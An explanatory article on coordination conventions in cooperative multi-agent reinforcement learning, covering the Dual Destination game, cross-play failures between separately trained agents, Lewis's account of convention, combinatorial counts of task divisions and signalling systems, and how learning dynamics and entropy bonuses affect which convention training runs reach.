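# Coordination conventions and the growing number of ways to divide a cooperative task

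## Cooperative tasks with more than one right answer

In a cooperative task, two or more agents share one reward, so whatever helps one of them helps the rest. Many such tasks have several best solutions. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Economists and philosophers have studied these coordination problems since the 1960s. They also arise in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to collect more reward. Agents that learn together settle on one solution, but separately trained teams may settle on incompatible ones, so combining one member from each of two excellent teams can produce a team that fails.

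### The Dual Destination game

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, built a nearly minimal example. A red agent and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a grid without walls. The grid has two green squares, equally far from both agents. At every step each agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put, and each can see the whole grid. They lose 1 point every step, whether or not anyone moves. While they stand on different green squares, they earn 3 points a step. They earn nothing if they stand on the same green square or if only one of them has reached a green square.

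A round lasts 100 steps. At best, a team loses 1 point on each of the three steps it takes to reach the right squares, then earns 3 − 1 = 2 points on each of the remaining 97, for a total of 194 − 3 = 191. (A team that stood on the right squares from the start would get 200, so perfect play earns 0.955 of that.) Red can go up while blue goes down, or the reverse. Both ways earn 191, and the rules favour neither.

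A *destination* is a place that an agent must reach for the team to earn its reward. It is the simplest kind of *subgoal*, which is any separable part of a task. A *joint strategy* is a full plan of what each agent on the team does, and the *division* is the part of that plan that assigns subgoals to agents. Different joint strategies can share the same division. On an open grid, an agent can usually reach the same square by several routes of equal length, so the game has two divisions but more joint strategies.

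A joint strategy is *valid* if it earns the best available team reward, or some stated share of it. The team loses 3 points for each step it arrives late, so if the threshold is 95% of the best reward of 191, a team can arrive three steps late (182 points) and still pass, but not four (179).

### Testing agents with partners from elsewhere

Let π1 be the red agent's strategy and π2 the blue agent's. The team return J(π1, π2) is the total reward the pair can expect over a round. The notation follows *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), which also gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones, a step the sums here omit.

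*Self-play* means training an agent with copies of itself, or with a fixed teammate that learns alongside it, to find the pair (π1, π2) that maximizes J. In the Dual Destination game, both divisions maximize J, so J alone gives no reason to choose one over the other. The tie comes from a *symmetry*, a relabelling of agents, places or actions that leaves the task unchanged. Turning the grid upside down and swapping the moves "up" and "down" leaves the game the same but turns each solution into the other.

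So something outside the task has to break the tie. In practice chance does it. A *training run* is one complete training from scratch, and its *seed* is the random number that makes it differ from other runs of the same method, for instance in the network's starting weights and in the moves that the agents happen to try early on. Suppose that run A ends with red going up and blue going down, and that run B ends the other way round. Now take red agents and blue agents from both runs and try every pairing:

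| | Blue from run A (goes down) | Blue from run B (goes up) |
|---|---|---|
| **Red from run A (goes up)** | 191 | −100 |
| **Red from run B (goes down)** | −100 | 191 |

The diagonal holds the pairs that trained together. Off the diagonal both agents head for the same square, and if neither gives way they pay the step cost a hundred times and earn nothing. *Cross-play* is the practice of testing agents from separate training runs together, and its results are the numbers off the diagonal. Every agent in the table is an expert by the measure of self-play. (Jha and colleagues found that self-play agents do indeed fail in cross-play on this game.)

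A low cross-play score shows that two agents do not work together, but a high one can mean either that they can adapt or that they happened to learn the same division of the task. If run B had picked the same division as run A, all four cells would read 191, though the agents would be no more flexible. Jha and colleagues raise this worry about their own tests in the cooking game Overcooked, where high cross-play scores could mean only that every run had learned to circle the kitchen clockwise. They therefore also paired agents trained with different methods.

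Researchers have also made two different choices about which strangers an agent should be ready for. *Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating at first meeting with a partner that trained separately by the same agreed method. Hu and colleagues describe it as a problem for independent teams of designers whose agents will have to work together, as when cars from different manufacturers meet in traffic. The designers may agree beforehand on a learning method, but not on the strategies that come out of it. Without this restriction, they could solve the problem by agreeing on a rule such as "red goes up".

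In *ad hoc teamwork*, an agent must cooperate at first meeting with a partner whose training method is unknown and may differ from its own. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues introduced the challenge in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010) with the example of a cyclist who falls in a foreign park. Several bystanders rush over and need to divide the work of calling an ambulance, checking the victim's breathing and looking for a doctor, but they share no language and do not know who has a phone or who knows first aid. To compare two candidate agents, Stone and colleagues propose drawing a team that can do the task, removing one member at random, and letting each candidate take the empty place in turn. The better team player is the candidate whose teams score higher over many draws.

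As Hu and colleagues point out, agents in work on ad hoc teams can usually learn about their teammates as they interact, whereas in the pure zero-shot case each agent arrives with a fixed strategy and has no time to revise it. A fixed strategy can still respond to what the partner does. For example, a red agent that follows the rule "go up if blue goes down, and down if blue goes up" would coordinate with blue agents from both runs in the table.

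### Going to the same place and going to different places

Coordination problems come in two kinds that look like opposites. In the first, the agents must choose the same thing. Hu and colleagues use a game in which two strangers earn a point only if they pull the same one of ten levers. Because they can't tell the levers apart, they can do no better than pick at random, and they succeed one time in ten. Two friends trying to meet in a city face the same kind of problem. In the second kind, which usually includes dividing work, the agents must choose different things. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, give the example of a search party, which does best when every member covers a different area. The Dual Destination game is also of this kind.

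The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), thought the difference between coordinating on the same action and coordinating on different actions "spurious". His example is a dropped telephone call. Exactly one of the two speakers should ring back, which seems to require them to do different things. But if the options are described as "ring back if you made the original call" and "ring back if you did not", the call resumes exactly when both choose the same option. The Dual Destination game can be redescribed in the same way. Suppose the two agents face each other across the grid, and each chooses between the green square on its own left and the one on its own right. They solve the game if both choose left or both choose right, just as drivers can all keep to the left or all keep to the right.

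Lewis is therefore correct for two agents and two destinations, and results about one sort of task carry over to the other. With three agents and three destinations, they no longer carry over so neatly. The agents can combine their choices in 27 ways, of which 3 succeed if they must all meet and 6 succeed if they must all separate. Renaming each agent's options doesn't change these counts. Lewis's argument correctly shows that any one successful combination can be described as "everyone does the same", but it does not make the full sets of successful combinations for the two tasks alike. How the number of solutions grows therefore depends on the sort of task.

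### What makes a solution a convention

Lewis wanted to explain how people can have conventions, above all those of language, without ever explicitly agreeing on them. He defined a convention as a self-sustaining regularity in behavior that solves a recurring coordination problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his conditions. Everyone in the group follows the regularity and expects the others to follow it. They have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Each prefers that everyone follow the regularity, provided that all or all but one do. There is also another regularity, incompatible with the first, that they would prefer everyone to follow if all or all but one followed it instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis's final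 version tolerates occasional exceptions. The condition about an alternative makes conventions arbitrary. Driving on the right, for example, is a convention because driving on the left would have worked too. A convention can begin when people hit on a solution by luck, repeat it because it worked, and in time come to rely on each other to repeat it.

Trained agents fit this account only in part. It would be a stretch to say that a small neural network knows what its partner knows, and a network that has only ever gone up need not represent the possibility of going down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection about humans from the philosopher Tyler Burge, who imagined an isolated people who believe that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still conventional, because they could have learned another that served the same purposes with about as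 much effort. On this view, the situation makes a convention arbitrary, and the participants need not be aware that it is. This fits self-play well, since a different seed could just as easily have produced the other division.

For trained agents, a *convention* can be one of several workable joint strategies, which each agent follows because it expects the other to follow it. This is a slightly weaker notion than Lewis had in mind, and "expects" need only mean that training has fitted the agent's moves to a partner that behaves in a certain way.

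### Why self-play gets away with it in zero-sum games

None of this seems to have held self-play back in competitive games. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, list backgammon, Go and two-player poker among the games in which forms of self-play have produced powerful programs. Those programs beat opponents they had never played before. Why do unfamiliar partners cause so much more trouble than unfamiliar opponents?

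The games on that list are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. If self-play converges, it finds a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies that are *best responses* to each other. A best response is a strategy that earns the most with a particular partner or opponent. Both solutions to the Dual Destination game are also Nash equilibria. The two kinds of game differ when one player follows one equilibrium and the other player follows another.

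Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 12*, prove that in a zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are two equilibria. Every equilibrium gives the first player the same payoff, v, and each equilibrium strategy has the best possible worst case. This means that x secures the first player at least v whatever the opponent does, and y′ holds the first player to at most v whatever the first player does. If the players use x and y′, the first player therefore gets exactly v and neither player can gain by switching, so (x, y′) is also an equilibrium. The players can calculate their strategies separately because each strategy's guarantee holds against anything the opponent does.

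In the Dual Destination game, "red up, blue down" and "red down, blue up" are both equilibria. If red follows the first and blue follows the second, both agents go up and score −100. Preparing for the worst doesn't help red choose either. If blue never leaves its starting square, the team scores −100 whatever red does, so all of red's strategies have the same worst case.

Jha and colleagues attribute the success of self-play in zero-sum games to their having only a single equilibrium. That is a little too strong, since a zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but self-play still works because they are interchangeable. Their observation about the training process seems sounder. In a zero-sum game, an agent keeps earning reward by exploiting its opponent's weaknesses, so each side keeps facing new behaviour. Two cooperating agents have no such incentive to change once they have found a solution.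 If red alone tries the other square, the team loses points, so red goes back, and the pair may never practise the division of the task that a future partner will use.

If a cooperative task has only one best joint strategy and every training run finds it, agents from separate runs will work together perfectly well, so a shared reward alone doesn't make coordination fail. Lewis treats problems with a single solution as more or less trivial, and adds that several solutions are harmless too when any mixture of them is also a solution. Coordination can also fail without full cooperation. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If each player works out one alone and takes a place in it, the players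 will almost certainly end up unevenly spaced.

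## Counting the ways to divide a task

The Dual Destination game has two agents and two green squares, so there are two ways to divide the task. Larger tasks can have many more, depending on whether the number of agents, destinations or both increases. Ten agents can each take a different one of ten destinations in 3,628,800 ways. With ten squares but only two agents, who must end on different squares, there are 90 ways.

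### One destination for each agent

Suppose n agents must occupy n destinations, one each, and any agent can take any destination. The first agent has n choices, the second has n − 1, and so on until the last agent has only one. The number of ways to divide the task is therefore n × (n − 1) × … × 1, or n! ("n factorial"), which is 2 for two agents, 6 for three and 24 for four.

*Decentralized Multi-Agents by Imitation of a Centralized Controller* (2019) describes cooperative navigation, a common test task in multi-agent learning in which N agents must cover N landmarks on a plane. At every step, the team loses points equal to the sum of the distances from each landmark to its nearest agent, plus one point for a collision. The distance penalty does not depend on which agent is nearest, so it is zero for all N! ways of placing one agent on each landmark.

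Having many possible divisions can be useful when a single program plans for every robot. *Motion Planning for Unlabeled Discs with Optimality Guarantees* (2015) considers disc-shaped robots that must move through a space full of obstacles until every goal has a robot on it. The robots are interchangeable, so any of them may take any goal, and a program that plans all the movements can choose whichever of the n! matchings is convenient. Having so many options causes trouble when each robot has to choose for itself without knowing what the others will do.

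When there are more destinations than agents, n agents can each take a different one of m destinations in m × (m − 1) × … × (m − n + 1) ways, which equals m!/(m − n)!. The product has one factor per agent, so for two agents it is m(m − 1). This grows roughly with the square of m, so doubling the number of destinations roughly quadruples the number of divisions. Adding destinations alone does not produce factorial growth.

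### Several destinations for each agent

Now suppose red and blue must visit k destinations between them, with each destination needing one visit. Each destination can go to either agent, so there are 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^k ways to divide the task, including two in which one agent does all the work.

A fuller plan also fixes the order in which each agent visits its destinations. Suppose red takes j of the k destinations. There are k!/(j!(k − j)!) ways to choose which ones, j! orders for red's visits and (k − j)! orders for blue's. The product is k! for every j. Since j can take k + 1 values, from 0 to k, there are (k + 1) × k! = (k + 1)! plans in total.

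The same result comes from writing the k destinations in a row and inserting a slash. Red visits everything to the left of the slash, in the order written, and blue visits everything to the right. The row has k! arrangements and the slash has k + 1 possible positions. Here are all the plans for two destinations (A and B) and for three (A, B and C):

| Red's share | Plans for k = 2 | Plans for k = 3 |
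|---|---|---|
| None | /AB, /BA | /ABC, /ACB, /BAC, /BCA, /CAB, /CBA |
| One | A/B, B/A | A/BC, A/CB, B/AC, B/CA, C/AB, C/BA |
| Two | AB/, BA/ | AB/C, BA/C, AC/B, CA/B, BC/A, CB/A |
| Three | | ABC/, ACB/, BAC/, BCA/, CAB/, CBA/ |

If the two shares must be equal, the slash must go in the middle, and k! plans remain. For ten destinations, that still leaves 3,628,800 of the 39,916,800 plans. An odd number of destinations can't be split equally, but if the shares may differ by one, the slash has two possible positions and 2 × k! plans remain.

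For n agents, the row contains k destinations and n − 1 slashes, so it has k + n − 1 positions. The slashes can occupy any n − 1 of these positions, and the destinations can fill the rest in k! orders. The count is therefore k!·C(k + n − 1, n − 1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Task | Formula | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n agents, n destinations, one each | n! | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 3,628,800 |
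| Two agents end on different destinations out of m | m(m − 1) | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 90 |
| Two agents cover k destinations, order ignored | 2^k | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Two agents cover k destinations, order counts | (k + 1)! | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 39,916,800 |
| The same, with equal shares | k! | 2 | – | 24 | – | 3,628,800 |
| Three agents cover k destinations, order counts | k!·C(k + 2, 2) | 12 | 60 | 360 | 2,520 | 239,500,800 |

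These counts include plans that leave an agent idle. *Genetic Algorithm for Solving Multiple Traveling Salesmen Problem using a New Crossover* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2018) requires every salesman to visit at least one city besides the shared home city. Under that rule, no slash can stand at either end of the row or next to another slash, so each slash must go in a different one of the k − 1 gaps between destinations. The count falls to k!·C(k − 1, n − 1). For two agents and three destinations, this leaves the 12 plans in the two middle rows of the list above.

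It is easy to count the same plan twice. One method that Singh and colleagues review lists all the cities in order and assigns a salesman to each, which gives k!·n^k codings for k cities and n salesmen. For two cities and two salesmen that is 8 codings, although there are only 6 plans, because when each salesman has one city, both orders of the list describe the same plan. Another method uses a row with dividers, as above, but labels each divider. This count is exact for two salesmen, who need only one divider. With three salesmen, swapping the two dividers gives a second coding of the same plan, so the method counts every plan twice. Singh and colleagues complain that such duplicates slow down a search program, which has to explore codings instead of plans.

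### Plans that look different but fit together

Even a correct count of plans can exaggerate the coordination problem. For example, a version of the Dual Destination game could be played on a five-by-five board, with red starting in the middle of the left edge and blue in the middle of the right edge. The green squares are immediately above and below the centre square. Each agent is three steps from each green square and has three shortest routes to it, since the single vertical move can come first, second or third.

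Red therefore has six fast routes, three up and three down, and so does blue. Of the 36 ways to pair them, 18 send the agents to different squares and earn the full 191 points. These 18 pairings follow only two conventions, either red goes up and blue goes down, or the reverse. Any of red's upward routes works with any of blue's downward routes, so if red turns early instead of late, blue has no reason to change its route.

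Two plans are rivals if exchanging one agent between them can make the team fail. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, use a related idea to find conventions among trained agents. They describe conventions as collections of mutually compatible strategies. The collections can overlap, because an adaptable agent can follow more than one convention. They start from a table of cross-play scores, and one of their methods groups agents whose rows are similar, meaning that they do well and badly with the same partners. On the five-by-five board, red's three upward routes have identical rows and would fall into one group.

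Their second method approximates the table with a smaller set of numbers that describe how strongly each agent belongs to each convention. It assumes that any two agents following the same convention are compatible. Sriraman and colleagues warn that this can be false when the players need distinct roles and the environment doesn't determine who has which. In the Dual Destination game, for example, two agents that both follow "go up" collide. The assumption holds if each agent's strategy covers both roles, such as "go up as red and down as blue". In both methods, someone must choose the number of conventions, although the data can guide the choice.

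The order of visits often doesn't affect whether two plans fit together. If the team only needs to visit A, B and C at some point, AB/C and BA/C are interchangeable, and the 24 plans reduce to 8 divisions. Some pairs of divisions fit together in only one direction. If red follows AB/C and blue follows A/BC, they cover everything and visit B twice, but if they swap plans, nobody visits B. A mixed pair succeeds when red's share includes everything that blue's plan leaves to red. Two different shares of the same size can't contain one another, so mixing two different equal divisions always leaves something unvisited.

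Order becomes part of the convention when the agents' timing has to match. Suppose the team earns one reward only when agents occupy A and C at the same time, and another only when they occupy B and D at the same time. If red visits A then B while blue visits C then D, the team collects both rewards. If red has learned to visit B then A, the team collects neither, even though red still covers A and B as blue expects.

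The travelling salesmen example has both kinds of difference. Suppose two salesmen start from the same city, each visits at least two others, and every road is equally long in both directions. Reversing either tour or exchanging the tours between the salesmen leaves the total length unchanged, so every best plan belongs to a family of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally good ones. Each salesman can choose his direction independently, but the two must agree on who takes which tour, so the family contains only two rival conventions.

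### What makes the count smaller

The formulas above assume that every division is equally good. Designers of test tasks often have to arrange this, and Jha and colleagues did so by placing the green squares equally far from both agents. On the five-by-five board, moving the upper green square one column towards red breaks the tie. Red is then two steps from it and blue is four, while both remain three steps from the lower square. In a round of H steps, a team that takes T steps to get both agents into place scores 2H − 3T.

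| Division | Original board | Upper square moved | Moved, with a 10-step round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red up, blue down | 3 steps, 191 points | 3 steps, 191 points | 3 steps, 11 points |
| Red down, blue up | 3 steps, 191 points | 4 steps, 188 points | 4 steps, 8 points |

Only one division is now best, but the other is just 3 points worse and still counts as valid at a threshold of 95% of the best reward. In a 100-step round, no position for the upper square on this board would disqualify it, because blue is never more than six steps from any square, which is just within the threshold. The distances determine which division is better, but the difference matters more in a shorter round. With only ten steps, the slower division gets 73% of the faster one's reward, and a rule that rewarded only teams in place by the third step would eliminate it.

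The two divisions also remain rivals on the new board, since mixing them still sends both agents to the same square.

With many agents, unequal distances usually leave one best division when the score counts every step by every agent, since two of the n! totals are unlikely to match exactly. Ties are more likely when the score depends only on when the last agent arrives, because two agents that arrive early can often exchange destinations without delaying the last arrival.

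Finding the best division can itself take a lot of computation. In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trained agents estimate how well they would do under each assignment of tasks, share the estimates at the start, and discard any assignment that another one beats. When the agents' situations differ, this selects assignments that suit them. But the method compares every permutation of the tasks, which could be intractable for large teams, according to the paper.

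A required order of steps reduces the number of plans in a different way. If the team must visit all k destinations in one fixed sequence, each agent must visit its own share in that sequence too, so the only remaining choice is which agent visits each destination. The number of plans falls from (k + 1)! to 2^k, or from almost 40 million to 1,024 for ten destinations.

Differences in ability can reduce the number of divisions even more. When two agents share k destinations, each destination that only one of them can reach halves the number of divisions. For three agents with one destination each, suppose the first can reach only A, the second A or B, and the third all three. The first must take A, which leaves B for the second and C for the third, so only one of the six divisions is possible. The same is true for any number of agents if each can reach all the destinations the previous agent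 can, plus one more.

An agent can use a partner's limits to rule out divisions only if it knows those limits. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) represents a partner's abilities as a list of ones and zeros, and each list rules out some joint plans. The agent usually can't see this list. For example, someone who leaves a bulky object for a household robot to carry may be unable to lift it or may have another plan. A robot that can't tell which must consider more divisions than the task allows.

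People also use plans that a count of the best solutions would leave out. Tisnikar and colleagues collected 225 recordings of 15 participants playing Overcooked and found that people often moved quite differently from the route a planning program predicted. Their method estimated abilities better when it compared each person with a varied set of planned routes. For human partners, it seems wiser to count every plan that is good enough than only the best ones.

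### How much information agreement takes

If N plans are equally good and neither agent has any reason to favour one, the agents need log2 N bits of shared information to agree on a plan. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and each answer can at best halve the number of plans left.

| Bits needed to name one plan | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n agents, n destinations, one each | 1.0 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 21.8 |
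| Two agents end on different destinations out of m | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Two agents cover k destinations, order ignored | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Two agents cover k destinations, order counts | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 25.3 |

The amount of information needed to identify one division grows much more slowly than the number of divisions. Twenty-two yes-or-no answers can identify one of 3.6 million divisions, and those answers fit in three typed characters at eight bits each. Factorial growth is therefore hardly an obstacle for agents that can exchange even a short message.

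Agents that have agreed on a rule beforehand need no messages. Cuff, Permuter and Cover (2009), in *Coordination Capacity*, point out that separate parties can produce any pattern of joint behaviour without communicating, provided that nobody outside dictates their actions and they all have the same random numbers, which they could get by feeding the current time into the same random number generator. A fixed rule such as "take the destinations from north to south, in alphabetical order of our names" would also pick one division for any number of agents, though zero-shot coordination rules out such agreements.

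The logarithm of the count can also overstate what agents need to know. Cuff and colleagues consider k tasks, one of which chance deals to the first worker. The second must pick a different one, and every other task should be equally likely. Without a message, the second worker's choice is open among k tasks, which is log2 k bits of uncertainty. Given the first worker's task it is open among k − 1, or log2(k − 1) bits. The message has to account for the difference, log2(k/(k − 1)). That is 1 bit for two tasks, 0.58 for three and only 0.15 for ten. (These are averages over a long series of assignments that the workers encode together, as nobody can send 0.15 of a bit in a single game.)

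As the number of destinations for two agents rises from two to ten, the information needed to name a division rises from 1 bit to 6.5, while the information needed to avoid choosing the same destination falls from 1 bit to 0.15. This is because most pairs of choices differ anyway when there are many destinations. Having more ways to divide a task therefore doesn't always make coordination harder.

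When every task needs a worker, the workers are less likely to divide the tasks correctly by luck. Cuff and colleagues also analyze a case with three workers and three tasks, where the first worker's task is again assigned at random and messages pass from each worker to the next. The second worker must receive log2 3, or 1.58 bits, which is enough to name the first worker's task outright. The third must receive 0.58 bits. If the first worker can write to both of the others directly, about 0.89 bits to each is enough.

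### Signalling systems

The same factorial appears in Lewis's signalling game. A sender sees which of n states the world is in and sends one of n signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of n acts. Each state has one correct act, and both players earn a point if the receiver chooses it. In a *signalling system*, the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver decodes every signal correctly. There are n! ways to match signals to states, and each leaves the receiver only one correct way to decode them, so the game has n! signalling systems. In *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, Skyrms (2008) writes out one system for three states and obtains the other five by permuting the signals.

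*A Tree Formulation for Signaling Games* (Dassiou and Glycopantis, 2013) gives the number of systems as m!/(m − n)! when there are m signals and only n states. This is the formula for n agents choosing among m destinations, with states in place of agents. Some signals go unused, and receivers may differ in how they would react to them, but these differences add no rival conventions because the receivers all work equally well with the same sender.

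Signalling systems are a small fraction of the ways the players could combine their rules. For n states and m signals, Pawlowitsch (2006), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*, counts m^n rules for the sender and n^m for the receiver. With as many signals as states, each player has n^n rules, and there are n^(2n) combinations. Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, gives the same formula but reports 8 combinations for the two-state game, where the formula gives 16. Two of those 16 are signalling systems, compared with 6 of 729 for three states and 120 of almost ten million for five.

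Signalling games also have equilibria that are not signalling systems. In one of Skyrms's examples, the sender always sends the same signal and the receiver always performs the act that suits the most likely state. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The Dual Destination game has a similar equilibrium in which both agents stay at their starting squares, because neither can earn anything by moving alone. A count of valid joint strategies leaves out these cases, which a count of equilibria would include.

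When n agents divide n destinations, each agent holds one part of the matching. In a signalling system, two players each hold the whole matching, so the number of conventions can grow factorially without adding agents. A mismatch is also often less damaging in a signalling system. In Skyrms's three-state system, the sender uses signals 3, 2 and 1 for states 1, 2 and 3. If the receiver has learned the same system but with the meanings of signals 1 and 2 swapped, it will act correctly in state 1 and incorrectly in the other two, so the pair succeeds a third of the time if the states are equally likely. By contrast, two agents that choose the same green square in the Dual Destination game never earn anything.

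## How separate training runs pick a division, and how often two picks fit

In the Dual Destination game, two separate training runs produce divisions that fit together half the time. With ten destinations, the rate may be nine in ten or one in 30,240, depending on the team's task.

### The saddle point between two conventions

A simpler version of the Dual Destination game has one choice per round. Red goes up with probability p and blue goes up with probability q. The team earns 1 point if they go different ways and nothing if they go the same way. Red goes up and blue goes down with probability p(1 − q), and the reverse happens with probability (1 − p)q, so the expected reward is

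R = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q − 2pq.

Many learning methods use *gradient ascent*, which repeatedly makes small changes in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. R changes at a rate of 1 − 2q as p increases, and at a rate of 1 − 2p as q increases. Red therefore learns to go up more often if blue goes up less than half the time, and less often if blue goes up more than half the time. Blue responds to red in the same way. If p and q are both exactly 1/2, both rates are zero and neither agent changes.

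This balance is unstable. Under gradient ascent, the difference p − q changes at a rate of (1 − 2q) − (1 − 2p) = 2(p − q), so any difference grows, and it grows faster as it gets larger. Meanwhile, p + q − 1, which measures how far the two agents together lean towards going up, changes at a rate of −2(p + q − 1), so it shrinks towards zero. The balance is therefore a *saddle point*, a point that attracts learners along one direction and repels them along another.

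Here is an example in which each step changes each probability by 0.05 times its rate:

| Step | Red goes up (p) | Blue goes up (q) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 49 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Both agents start with a high probability of going up, and red's is one percentage point higher than blue's. Each earns more when it differs from the other, so at first both become less likely to go up. By step 20 they earn about as much as if each chose by tossing a fair coin, and their reward barely changes over the next ten steps. Meanwhile, the gap between their probabilities grows by a tenth at every step, until red always goes up and blue always goes down. If their starting probabilities were swapped, blue would end up going up and red would end up going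 down.

Real agents have to estimate the rates from the rounds they play, so chance in those rounds can also affect which division they settle on. Even if p and q start out equal, a few early rounds in which red happens to go up and blue down can push the agents toward one division.

Once the agents have settled, neither gains by changing alone, as in the original game. Red also can't move the pair to the other convention by itself, because if blue always goes down, q is zero and p would have to be negative.

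Research on learning in games reaches the same conclusion. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) studies the version where two agents must make the same choice. Under gradient ascent, both conventions are stable and the even mixture is unstable. Learners can settle at the mixture only if at least one of them uses a learning rule that is itself unstable. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) studies a different rule, under which options that do better than average become more common. It proves that the agents reach the mixture only if they start on a dividing curve. From anywhere else, they reach the convention on their side of the curve.

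### Why runs may favour some conventions

If the task and the training method both treat up and down alike, every possible run has an equally likely mirror image that ends in the opposite convention, so the two conventions come up equally often. Simulations in *Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games* (2022) fit this. In a game with two such conventions, simple learners went to the one nearest their starting point and reached each about half the time.

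The argument also applies to larger symmetries. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints about colour or number. The five colours are interchangeable, so there are 5! = 120 ways to relabel them. A training run is as likely to learn that a red hint means "play your first card" as it is to learn that a blue hint does. In *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024) measured how much agents depend on such choices by relabelling the colours for one partner and recording how much the pair's score changed. The score changed much more for agents trained with two methods that have no safeguard against arbitrary conventions than for agents trained with two methods designed to avoid them.

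Relabelling can't turn every convention into every other. When two agents share three destinations, for example, it can't turn a division in which one agent does everything into one in which both agents work. Training runs may therefore reach one kind of division far more often than the other, even if both earn the same reward.

Differences in reward also affect which convention training reaches, though sometimes less than one might expect. *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (2014) plots a game in which two agents earn 1 point if both choose the first option, 3 points if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. More starting points lead to the better convention than to the worse one. Under plain gradient ascent, a straight line separates the two groups of starting points, and one eighth of evenly spread starting points lead to the convention worth 1 point.

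In the Dual Destination game, moving one green square a step closer to red made one division worth 191 points and the other 188, with −100 for a misfit. Suppose each agent commits to a square at the start of the round. The border between the two conventions then moves from p = q to p = q − δ, where

δ = (191 − 188) / (191 + 188 + 2 × 100) = 0.005.

The numerator is the advantage of the better division, and the denominator is the total gain of the two divisions over a misfit. The shift is so small that only 50.5% of evenly spread starting points lead to the better division. In a ten-step round, where the rewards are 11, 8 and −10, the share rises to 57%. A small advantage therefore hardly affects which convention a learner settles on, though it would be enough for a planner to choose the better division.

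*Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) analyzes a family of coordination games with two conventions. Almost every starting point leads to one of the two, so average performance depends on what share of starting points leads to each. Larger games can have many stable outcomes. In an example from *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021), two agents choose which network to join, and there are 13 stable outcomes with different total rewards. Random starting points lead to different outcomes, including poor ones that neither agent can improve alone.

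Runs agree more often when they favour some conventions over others. If only identical conventions fit, and a run picks convention i with probability r_i, two independent runs agree with probability r_1² + r_2² + …, summed over all conventions. For two conventions, this is 50% if runs pick evenly and 78% if they pick one convention seven times in eight.

### When separate runs agree

The training method can change how often runs agree even when the task stays the same. Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with each of several methods, varying the seed and the network design. With one method, agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with (self-play), but only 2.52 with partners from other runs (cross-play). Adding a side task, in which each network also learned to predict whether a card was ready to play or discard, raised the cross-play score to 17.65 and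 hardly changed the self-play score, which was 24.09. Every convention was still available to the agents, but Hu and colleagues think the side task encouraged them to act on what they knew about the cards, which is the same for every run.

Agreement can also be partial. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) compared five Hanabi training runs and found that they agreed closely on the most common kinds of play. Every large disagreement involved a kind that made up less than 1% of plays.

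Another way to make runs agree is to reward randomness, which many training methods do with an *entropy* term, a bonus for unpredictable choices. In the one-choice game above, a bonus of weight α pulls each probability towards 1/2. Near the saddle point, the difference p − q then grows at a rate of 2 − 4α times its size, instead of twice its size. If α is above 1/2, the difference shrinks and every run ends at the even mixture.

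Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, prove a general version of this for learners that store a separate set of probabilities for every situation. In any cooperative task, if the weight on the bonus is large enough, training leads to the same joint strategy from every starting point, so agents from separate runs do as well together as agents from one run. They may still do poorly. In the one-choice game, two agents that toss coins succeed half the time, no better than randomly matched agents from separate runs without the bonus. Forkel and colleagues found that a larger bonus greatly improved cross-play in Hanabi and Overcooked, but in Yokai, another cooperative game, the weight that made all runs agree led to a very poor strategy.

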